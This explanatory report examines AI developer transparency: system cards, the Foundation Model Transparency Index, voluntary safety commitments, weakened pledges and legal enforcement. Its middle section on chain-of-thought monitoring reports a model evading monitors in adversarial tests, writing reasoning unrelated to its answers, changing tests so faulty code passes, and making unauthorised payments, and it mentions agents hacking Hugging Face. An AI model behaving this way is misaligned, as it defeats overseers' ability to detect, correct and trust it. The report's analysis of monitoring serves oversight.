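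Companies sometimes make mistakes in their system cards that nobody else could have found. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 on only the public training questions from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. It then corrected Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) to say that it had also trained the model on the benchmark's public test questions. Outsiders could not have discovered this without seeing the training data. The published scores may still be sound, because they came from a separate set of questions that Anthropic had not used for training. OpenAI misconfigured its HealthBench evaluation of Astra and corrected the scores 19 days after publication, but in that case other people could have run the test themselves.

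Readers can also compare a system card with the company's other documents. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic had changed which biological and chemical capabilities count as dangerous. The old description covered models that could significantly help attackers. The new one covers only models that could replace scarce, world-leading experts, a harder standard to meet. Anthropic called the change a revision in its safety framework but a clarification in its system card. Mowshowitz had a good point, and he could make it only because Anthropic had published both documents.

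Checking model cards takes time, and a single card may cover more than one product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released in two forms with different safeguards. A group called Free Systems has tried to make cards easier to compare by turning them into trading cards that show the safety evidence for each model and the gaps in that evidence (*Model Cards*).

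The biggest gap in the Astra card is its account of how OpenAI made the model. The section on data and training does not name any data sources or give the amount of data or compute. It describes the datasets as diverse and otherwise reports only that OpenAI filtered the data, partly to reduce personal information, and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach Astra to reason before answering.

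### How the transparency index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows that this gap is typical. Wan and colleagues, a team from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, score companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, known as indicators, and give one point for each yes. The indicators cover three domains:

- **Upstream** (34 indicators) covers what went into the model. One indicator asks for the five largest sources of licensed data.
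- **Model** (30 indicators) covers the model itself and its release. One asks whether the developer tested the model's risks before release and published the results at the same time.
- **Downstream** (36 indicators) covers use and its consequences. One asks which five enterprises use the model most.

For the 2025 edition, the team asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models, and seven agreed. The team itself wrote reports for six others it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company explained that its staff were too busy.

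Two researchers scored each indicator separately, and they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. The companies then had a week to send an initial response, and many followed it with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, they clarified or corrected their disclosures on about 19 indicators and gained almost 10 points, while AI21 Labs gained 19 points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into the index, though new information published at a researcher's request still counts as transparency.

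For the six companies that had not written reports, the team also had an AI agent search for public information. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company, while the researchers found it on 8. The agent also returned irrelevant material, so someone still had to check its work. If experts can miss a disclosure after weeks of looking, most customers and legislators are unlikely to find it.

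### What the index found

The average score was 40.69 out of 100.

| Company | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 | Who wrote the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company |
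| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | New | Index team |

The three companies at the top sell mainly to other businesses. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask about the training data before it buys. Ordinary chatbot users rarely ask about it. This fits the economic argument that companies disclose information voluntarily when customers care about it and can use it.

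Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. The researchers have no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose, although Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. If the five companies were competing strongly to be the most transparent, one of them would probably have scored well above the others.

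A company can score much higher on some topics than on others, which its total doesn't show. The next table gives the percentage of points that five of the best-known developers earned on some of the index's topics, along with the average for all 13 companies.

| Topic | Average | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer acquired its data | 31 | 25 | 33 | 33 | 8 | 0 |
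| Size and content of the data | 15 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute, energy and water | 26 | 0 | 11 | 22 | 0 | 11 |
| Risks | 32 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Safeguards trained into the model | 37 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| How the model should behave | 67 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Usage | 25 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Impact | 29 | 29 | 29 | 14 | 14 | 0 |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a fair amount about risks and safeguards but almost nothing about how they built their models, and each earned at most 3 of the 34 upstream points. How the companies rank therefore depends on whether the reader is more worried about a catastrophe or about copyright.

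Companies disclosed the least about training data. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although journalists have reported many licensing deals. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model's abilities, so readers cannot tell how much of a high score is due to training on the test questions.

Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute for their final training runs or the cost of building their models. IBM estimated $10 million and Writer $7 million to $8 million, a small fraction of the cost of a leading model. Ten companies published none of the key facts about the environmental impact of building their models. No company gave detailed figures for how much people use its flagship model, which are needed to estimate the model's total harm or benefit.

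Companies gave different reasons for withholding information. Google argued that exact compute figures, combined with other details about a model, could help competitors or attackers reconstruct its methods. It also warned that details about training data could help people poison that data by planting harmful material where the company will collect it. For 27 indicators, Anthropic gave the same answer, saying the information was proprietary and keeping it private protected its competitive advantage. Readers cannot judge from such a general reason whether secrecy is necessary in each case. Copyright holders can also use information about training data in court, which gives companies another, unstated reason to withhold it. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright lawsuit.

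Security is a less convincing excuse for secrecy than it may seem. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their model weights from theft. Wan and colleagues think companies can provide the detail the index requires with little or no loss of security.

The index is an imperfect measure of how much useful information developers publish. Publishing terms of use, which every company did, counts as much as publishing the results of risk tests, which four did. A developer can also earn a point for information it lacks by naming the party that has it. IBM earned 80% of the points on usage and Writer earned 100%, yet both reported that they lack important information about how their customers use their models.

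### Did transparency collapse in 2025?

The average score fell by about 17 points in a year, from 58 in 2024. Most of that fall came from a change in which companies the team scored. The nine companies scored in both years lost only 5 or 6 points on average, as calculated from the published changes. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, and five companies from the 2024 edition were no longer included.

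Even for those nine companies, the 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable, because the test got harder. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 had changed substantially, and only 9 stayed the same. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 by describing its model's capabilities in terms as vague as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically worked on in post-training.

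The team also gathered the information differently. In 2024 it scored only companies that submitted their own reports. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Companies can use these reports to publish new facts, and in 2024 they did so on 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025, the companies that wrote reports averaged 54 points and the others averaged 25 (calculated from the individual scores). Companies that refuse to take part may also be more secretive in general, so the method probably does not explain the whole difference.

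The earlier rise from 37 to 58 is misleading for the same reason. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition in 2023, but for the first edition the team searched for public information itself.

But some companies did become more secretive. Meta's score fell 29 points even though it wrote its own report in both years. It did not publish a technical report for Llama 4, and it disclosed the type of chip it had used but no longer how many. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, but its loss is harder to interpret because it did not write a report in 2025 and the team scored a closed model instead of an open one. IBM and Writer improved their scores even though the test was harder, so it was possible for companies to do so.

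The 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Wan and colleagues expected later scores for training data to rise because the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. They designed their new indicators to match the EU's template.

### Looking inside a model

Even if OpenAI had earned all 100 points, it could not have fully explained why Astra gives a particular answer. Interpretability research tries to find such explanations by working out what parts of a model do.

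Researchers can run a model on many passages, record the activity of its neurons, and look for a pattern of activity that accompanies a particular idea. A pattern might appear in 95 of 100 passages about Paris and only 2 of 100 about other cities. This is only a correlation, so the researchers next suppress the pattern while the model answers questions. If the model can no longer name the capital of France but can still name those of Spain and Italy, the pattern probably helps produce the answer "Paris".

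This is better evidence than asking the model how it knew, because it shows that changing something inside the model changes the answer. But the explanation is partial. The pattern may have other effects in passages that nobody tested, and the model may sometimes reach the same answer without it. The researchers also chose the label "Paris", and "French cities" might fit just as well.

These limits matter more when researchers are looking for deception. If they find a pattern that accompanies lies about arithmetic, its absence does not prove that the model is telling the truth about whether it has deleted a file. A detector's alarms are also less reliable when deception is rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million answers, it will catch 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and also flag 9,999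 honest ones, so only about 1% of its alarms will be correct. Such a detector may be good enough to choose which answers a person should examine, but not to certify that a model is honest.

Repeating an interpretability experiment requires the model's weights, so most outsiders can check a published result only if the developer has released them. Five of the 13 companies in the index had done so for their flagship models.

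### Reading a chain of thought

A chain of thought is much easier to read than neuron activity. If it includes a plan to change a test so that the model's faulty program passes, a person or another model can detect the plan. OpenAI uses chains of thought to monitor its models, and the results in its system cards depend partly on that text.

A model's chain of thought may leave out some of its reasoning, and the reasons it includes may not be the ones that determined the answer. In one of OpenAI's tests with health questions, changing the question shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of the change. Similarly, a doctor might adopt a patient's guess about the diagnosis but mention only the symptoms in the notes.

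A model's chain of thought can also be unrelated to the question it is answering. When OpenAI asked Astra a factual question and told it not to reason about the question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. Two earlier models given the same instruction still discussed the question. Astra didn't need to write out any reasoning to answer, so an innocent chain of thought proves little about how a model reached an easy answer. It is better evidence when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning.

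OpenAI measures how informative chains of thought are by asking a second model, the monitor, a question about what the first model did and comparing its answer with what happened. The score is the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent behaviour it clears, so a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing.

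By this measure, Astra's chain of thought was less informative than Sol's at most lengths. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and it narrowed when Astra wrote more. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring, mostly in adversarial tests where OpenAI had told it to try. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside ordinary text about something else. Monitors were much better at detecting sabotage when they had access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

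OpenAI released Astra anyway, because its other tests suggested that the model was less likely than Sol to break rules. Some of that evidence may be weaker than it looks, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour in the 54,218 coding tasks by examining the models' chains of thought. If Astra's chain of thought reveals less, the monitor may have flagged it less often even when it behaved just as badly. This probably does not explain the whole improvement. In the difficult workplace tests, OpenAI counted outcomes such as unauthorised payments. Without the approval policy, the overall rate of misbehaviour in those tests was 3.4% for Astra and 18.8% for Sol.

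OpenAI is looking for ways to reverse the decline and other methods of monitoring, including some that use a model's internal activity. It has also promised not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. The card's discussion of that promise doesn't specify the limit, though OpenAI planned to explain more in the following months. Until OpenAI gives a number, nobody outside the company can tell whether a later model has crossed the limit.

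## What have companies promised governments, and have they kept their promises?

OpenAI made its promise about chains of thought on its own initiative, and it can decide for itself what the "limit" means. Companies have also made promises to governments, at the White House in 2023 and 2026 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. No AI-specific law required these promises. A promise can still influence a company if outsiders can check whether the company has kept it, because recruits, customers and legislators can then react. Many of the promises so far have been too vague to check, or have concerned things that only the company can see.

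### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments that the Biden administration had asked for. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

Three of the commitments bear most directly on disclosure:

- **Testing.** Companies would have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. The tests would cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves, and social harms such as discrimination.
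- **Information sharing.** Companies would "work toward" telling each other and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
- **Public reporting.** Companies would publish their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, along with the results of safety tests.

The other five were to protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated images and audio, study AI's risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

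The original seven companies promised these things only for models more powerful overall than any model then available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore have released a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it and still have kept its word. For the companies that joined in September, the commitments covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one. All the companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

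*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using a method based on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6%. The disagreements came largely from the wording of the commitments. For example, one commitment was to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The researchers decided that a company had to say it had such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or some authority.

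The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30, and Apple came last with 4. The table shows the percentage of points on each commitment for five of the 16 companies and the average for all 16.

| Commitment | Average | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 35 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 67 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
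| Protecting model weights | 17 | 67 | 67 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Identifying AI-generated content | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Public reporting | 64 | 71 | 100 | 86 | 71 | 14 |
| Research on risks to society | 55 | 75 | 50 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35 | 67 | 0 | 67 | 67 | 0 |
| **All 30 indicators** | 53 | 83 | 80 | 77 | 67 | 13 |

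The score of 92% for identifying AI-generated content overstates how well companies did, because half of them did not make image or audio models and got the points automatically. Excluding this commitment, the average company earned about 47% of the remaining points, as calculated from the published scores.

All 16 companies publicly described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Companies advertise capabilities anyway, so the commitment to public reporting made no visible difference there, and it made little visible difference to safety evaluations, which companies had no such reason to publish. Only seven companies showed that they had red-teamed their models internally, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered all the listed risks.

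The scores on information sharing show how a company can satisfy a weak promise. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum where they could develop shared safety standards, because all belonged to a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute had set up. It was unclear whether anyone shared warnings there. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements that let the institute test their models.

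### Does a low score mean a broken promise?

The lowest score was for protecting model weights. Eleven companies earned nothing, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, which counts Palantir as earning full marks, but its list of companies with no points includes Palantir.)

A company with no points may still protect its weights well, because Wang and colleagues gave points only for public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish information only under the public reporting commitment. Meta could have excellent security and good reason to say little about it. But for each security point, at least one company published enough to earn it, so the others could probably reveal more without helping thieves. The low scores are better evidence that nobody can check whether companies kept the promise than that most of them broke it.

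High scores are similarly limited, because Wang and colleagues used only evidence from the companies themselves, not leaks, journalism or outside analysis. OpenAI had full marks for testing at the end of 2024. In 2026 its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The New York Times* later reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months earlier. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the newspaper had seen emails in which executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. These events came after the period Wang and colleagues studied, so they do not contradict the score, but they show why a document describing a testing programme is weak evidence of how the company will behave when it is in a hurry.

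Some companies also judged their own compliance generously. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting, because the information-sharing commitment was about telling companies and governments things the public did not already know. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic was more helpful, publishing a page that lists its commitments to various governments and what it has done about each, so readers can dispute particular claims.

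It is harder to tell whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies 41%. Signing early might have led to better practices, but Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the first companies' practices already fitted the commitments better. Nobody recorded what each company was doing in June 2023, so we can't measure how much its practices changed afterwards.

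The commitments also depended on a government that wanted companies to keep them. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Only some explicitly said they would. Inflection said its commitments remained in place, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The new administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI but did not cancel the commitments, which left them in place with no official responsible for asking about them.

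### Seoul, 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They were a more international group than the one that signed the White House commitments. They included the leading American developers, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

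Each company's main promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This was much easier to check than anything in the White House commitments. The framework would identify the level at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risks below it. If the company could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model.

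In 2025, METR listed twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten of them were among the original Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The six signatories missing from the list were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. So most of the companies with the most powerful models had done what they promised, at least in form. IBM was missing even though it came first in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, so a company can evidently be very open about its data and still not publish a plan for catastrophic risks. Such a plan matters less, though, for a company whose models are well behind the leading ones.

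The promise to publish a framework is also easy to keep. The Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, and a framework can be full of qualifications, such as the "may" and "aim to" in many companies' promises to share information. A company can therefore keep its summit promise by publishing a framework that commits it to very little.

### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier sets of commitments, were not among the six.

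The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and prevents them from hacking computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
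3. An independent external auditor assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The third and fourth layers are an improvement on 2023, when the companies did not agree to outside checks on whether they kept their promises. But under the accord the auditor reports to the board, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish the findings or send them to the government. An auditor could discover that a company's monitoring misses half of its agents' attempts to break into other systems, and the company could still truthfully tell customers that an independent firm had audited it.

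Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord also provides no common auditor and no single method of testing. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. A company that can choose both its auditor and the test can choose a lax auditor, and outsiders can learn almost nothing from that auditor's approval.

Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* adds that the accord has no penalties and that no federal agency supervises compliance. It still considers the accord valuable because banks and public companies already use a similar arrangement, in which people other than managers also judge whether the managers' controls work. It also argues that a government rule prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. That is a good reason to keep detailed technical rules out of law, but not to keep the audits private. A bank's auditors work under professional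 standards, and regulators also examine the bank.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start. The text acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Duball reports that Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, objected that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies could reduce the risks.

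### What the companies must do by January

The accord itself had no timetable. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on the first dates. The wording of the White House's statement, as quoted by CNA (2026) and, for the roadmap, in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), varies from one item to the next:

| What each company is to do | Date | How the White House describes the promise |
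|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed to" it |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor its models | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed to" it |
| Have minimum internal standards for its controls | 31 January 2027 | The companies "committed to" it |
| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The companies "will aim to" do it |

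Press accounts differ on whether these dates are binding. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls them binding, citing the news site Semafor. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as describing "official deadlines" for a "nonbinding accord", which fits the White House's wording better. Officials can set a date for a voluntary action without making the action compulsory, and LaCasse also writes that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. The phrase "will aim to" is especially weak, because a company whose board committee never meets could still say it had aimed to hold the meeting.

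The statement also sets no date for the most important step, which is having technical controls that work. The companies only have to announce a timeline for the controls by 31 December, so a company could meet all four dates and still have no new monitoring in February. LaCasse writes that the controls themselves are due by 31 January, but the statement mentions only minimum standards for them.

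The order of the steps is also a little odd. Companies are to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work without knowing what to measure the company against. The board committee's review of compliance is due the same day as the standards. A company can avoid both problems by writing its standards early, but it isn't required to.

None of the four dates had passed by 4 December 2026, so the accord had no compliance record. Outsiders will soon be able to check the roadmaps, which the companies have agreed to announce. Outsiders can also check whether a company has an auditor if it names the firm, but they cannot easily check the internal standards or the board meeting unless the company publishes something about them.

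### "Transparent by design"

The day after the White House issued its dates, the Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, published ten principles for AI, called the Dumfries House Principles. King Charles had met AI leaders in September at Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, and Ditchley then developed the text with participants in confidential talks. According to *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026), people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon were among those who worked on the principles.

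One of the principles is that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design". This doesn't commit anyone to disclosing anything in particular. "Transparent" could mean that a chatbot tells users it is a machine, that a developer publishes its sources of training data, or that engineers can understand a model's internal computations. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra does not name any data sources, and readers can't tell from the principle whether that counts as a failure to be transparent.

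It is unclear who has promised to follow the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls the companies signatories, while Constantin writes that people from the companies helped develop the text. An employee who helps write a principle does not necessarily commit the employer to it. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) calls the principles voluntary, and LaCasse writes that it is unclear whether they are binding.

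In fairness, Ditchley's launch text, carried by IT-Online (2026), says the principles offer values and limits for judging future choices and do not prescribe a regulatory system. Sir John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them and described what engineers would have to add, including clarity about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. A somewhat firmer passage, which Infobae quotes from *The Guardian*, says that absolute limits on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems will need an international agreement, which leaves governments to set them. It also says that anyone who develops dangerous capabilities without safeguards should be held to account.

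Four days before Ditchley published the principles, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for something more specific, an international agreement under which developers would be open about what they know and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how they manage risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes his plan to negotiate this "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The UK AI Security Institute is to publish details of possible international standards beforehand. If those standards specify what developers must report and how quickly, it may become possible to test whether a developer is "transparent by design".

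### Promises that companies have changed

A company that no longer wants to keep a promise can rewrite it. The most important example is Anthropic's promise to pause.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pausing development of a model if it did not have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this pledge, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

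There is a serious argument for this condition. If Anthropic stopped while its rivals continued, they would soon have the most capable models, and Anthropic would have less influence over how the industry handled the risks. Anthropic would be in the position of the developer in the earlier game that gets 0 for being cautious while its rival races. An unconditional promise might not be credible anyway, because everyone would expect the company to break it once keeping it did the company enough harm.

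But the condition removes the promise when it would matter most. Only one company at a time can have a significant lead over all the others, so if every developer adopted the same policy, at most one would have to pause. When two companies are nearly level, neither would have to pause, and a close race is when developers are most tempted to neglect safety. The conditional promise therefore gives a rival little reassurance.

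It also fits awkwardly with what Anthropic signed in Seoul. Companies there agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for a company without a lead. Anthropic could avoid an outright contradiction because it sets its own thresholds, but that is a weakness in the Seoul text more than a sign that the two documents are consistent.

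In return, the new policy gives the public safety roadmaps and Risk Reports. The second Risk Report revealed that Anthropic's biological filters had been off for its contractors. Such disclosures help people who can use them to demand action, but Anthropic is no longer obliged to stop if it reports that its safeguards are inadequate.

OpenAI had already given itself a similar option. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The reason is much the same as Anthropic's, that one company's restraint achieves less when others show none. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

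The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, found the same tendency more widely. Its July 2026 AI Safety Index graded nine companies, none higher than a C+. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments.

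The grades depend on how the institute weights different practices, and a company could reasonably disagree with a campaigning organisation about that. The claim about weakened commitments is easier to assess, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy, as Mowshowitz did with Anthropic's definition of dangerous biological and chemical capabilities. A change doesn't always weaken a commitment, since a company may discover that an old threshold was impossible to measure or triggered burdensome safeguards for a harmless model. It should then be able to say what it learned and show that the new rule provides as much protection.

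A company that weakens a promise does not always behave worse afterwards. Anthropic postponed a major training run nine months after dropping its pledge, and OpenAI paused its own training in September despite the cost. But nobody could have relied on these pauses in advance, and the main purpose of a promise is to let others rely on it. A rival deciding whether to slow down, or a legislator deciding whether a law is necessary, needs to know what the company will do in future.

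### What would make a promise enforceable?

No one can enforce a promise without being able to tell whether the company has broken it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suited to the company making them, and publicly verifiable. The 2023 commitments met none of these criteria. They used terms such as "protecting children" without defining them. Companies that mostly did not develop models promised to protect model weights, and there was no mechanism for monitoring what companies did.

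Under the 2023 text, companies would "work toward information sharing" about dangerous capabilities. A stricter version might, for example, require a company to notify CAISI within 15 days of finding that a model had reached a dangerous capability listed in the company's safety framework, and to publish the number of notifications every six months. CAISI could then say whether the published number was correct, even if the details stayed secret. Wang and colleagues suggest a simpler step that would suit almost any commitment. Six months after signing, each company would publish a report on what it had done about each promise and what it had changed as a result.

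Even precise promises need penalties for companies that break them. Under the White House accord, an auditor may well notice a broken promise, but nobody is responsible for penalizing the company.

In principle, the US government could use existing law to hold companies to their voluntary promises. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company made the statement voluntarily.

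The FTC has used this law against broken promises about privacy. In 2011 it accused Facebook of deceiving users about how it handled their data. Facebook settled by agreeing to an order that restricted its conduct, but it paid no fine. The FTC later concluded that Facebook had violated the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

The FTC could apply the same reasoning to an AI company that advertised independent audits it had never commissioned, or told customers that it tested every model for biological risks when it did not. Other cases would be much harder:

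- **Vague promises.** A company that "will aim to" hold a board meeting has said nothing that a missed meeting would prove false.
- **Changed plans.** A company that sincerely promised to pause in 2023 and openly withdrew the promise in 2026 may not have misled anyone at either time. The FTC would have a better case if the company had never meant to pause, or had kept advertising the promise after abandoning it.
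- **Promises that do not affect customers' choices.** A business that buys a programming assistant may not care whether the developer shares information about weapons with the government. The company could argue that even a false statement about this did not matter to the buyer, although the FTC usually presumes that explicit claims do matter.

Consumer law is in any case designed to protect buyers, not the other people whom a catastrophe would harm.

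On 30 September 2026, the day after the companies signed the accord, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). An investigation doesn't establish that anyone has broken the law, but the FTC can demand internal documents, which might reveal whether a company's staff believed its safety claims when it made them. Wang and colleagues could not have had this evidence because they worked from public documents. The White House may not be keen to support such a case. Duball points out that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI, after the signing, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

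Investors may also be able to enforce some promises. Anthropic is now a public company, and American securities law lets shareholders sue over false statements that matter to the value of their shares. This gives lawyers a reason to examine what the company says about its safety controls, and gives the company a reason to warn investors about everything that might go wrong. Duball reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models' growing ability to act on their own could increase the potential for harm. Such a warning is a useful disclosure, but it also protects the company if the harm occurs.

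A government can create a stronger obligation by putting the promise in a contract. If a department buys a model on the condition that an external firm audits the developer every year, it can refuse to pay or cancel the contract when the audit does not happen. This works only while the company wants the government's business and the department would rather give up the model than the audit. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government customer may instead press for fewer restrictions.

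All of these methods make it risky for companies to promise anything specific. A company that commits to notify CAISI within 15 days can be penalised for missing the deadline, but a promise to "prioritise safety" is too vague to enforce. If the law punishes only broken promises, cautious lawyers will advise companies to make fewer promises and word them loosely. Companies would then face more legal risk the more they volunteered, and none if they stayed silent. Governments can remove the advantage of staying silent by requiring every frontier developer to make the same specific commitments.

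## What does the law require developers to disclose?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have begun to impose disclosure requirements on AI developers by law. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the third such state law and the first to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's AI Act is older and covers many other uses of AI, but it has a chapter on general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT.

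The American entries in this table come from the statutes as printed in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
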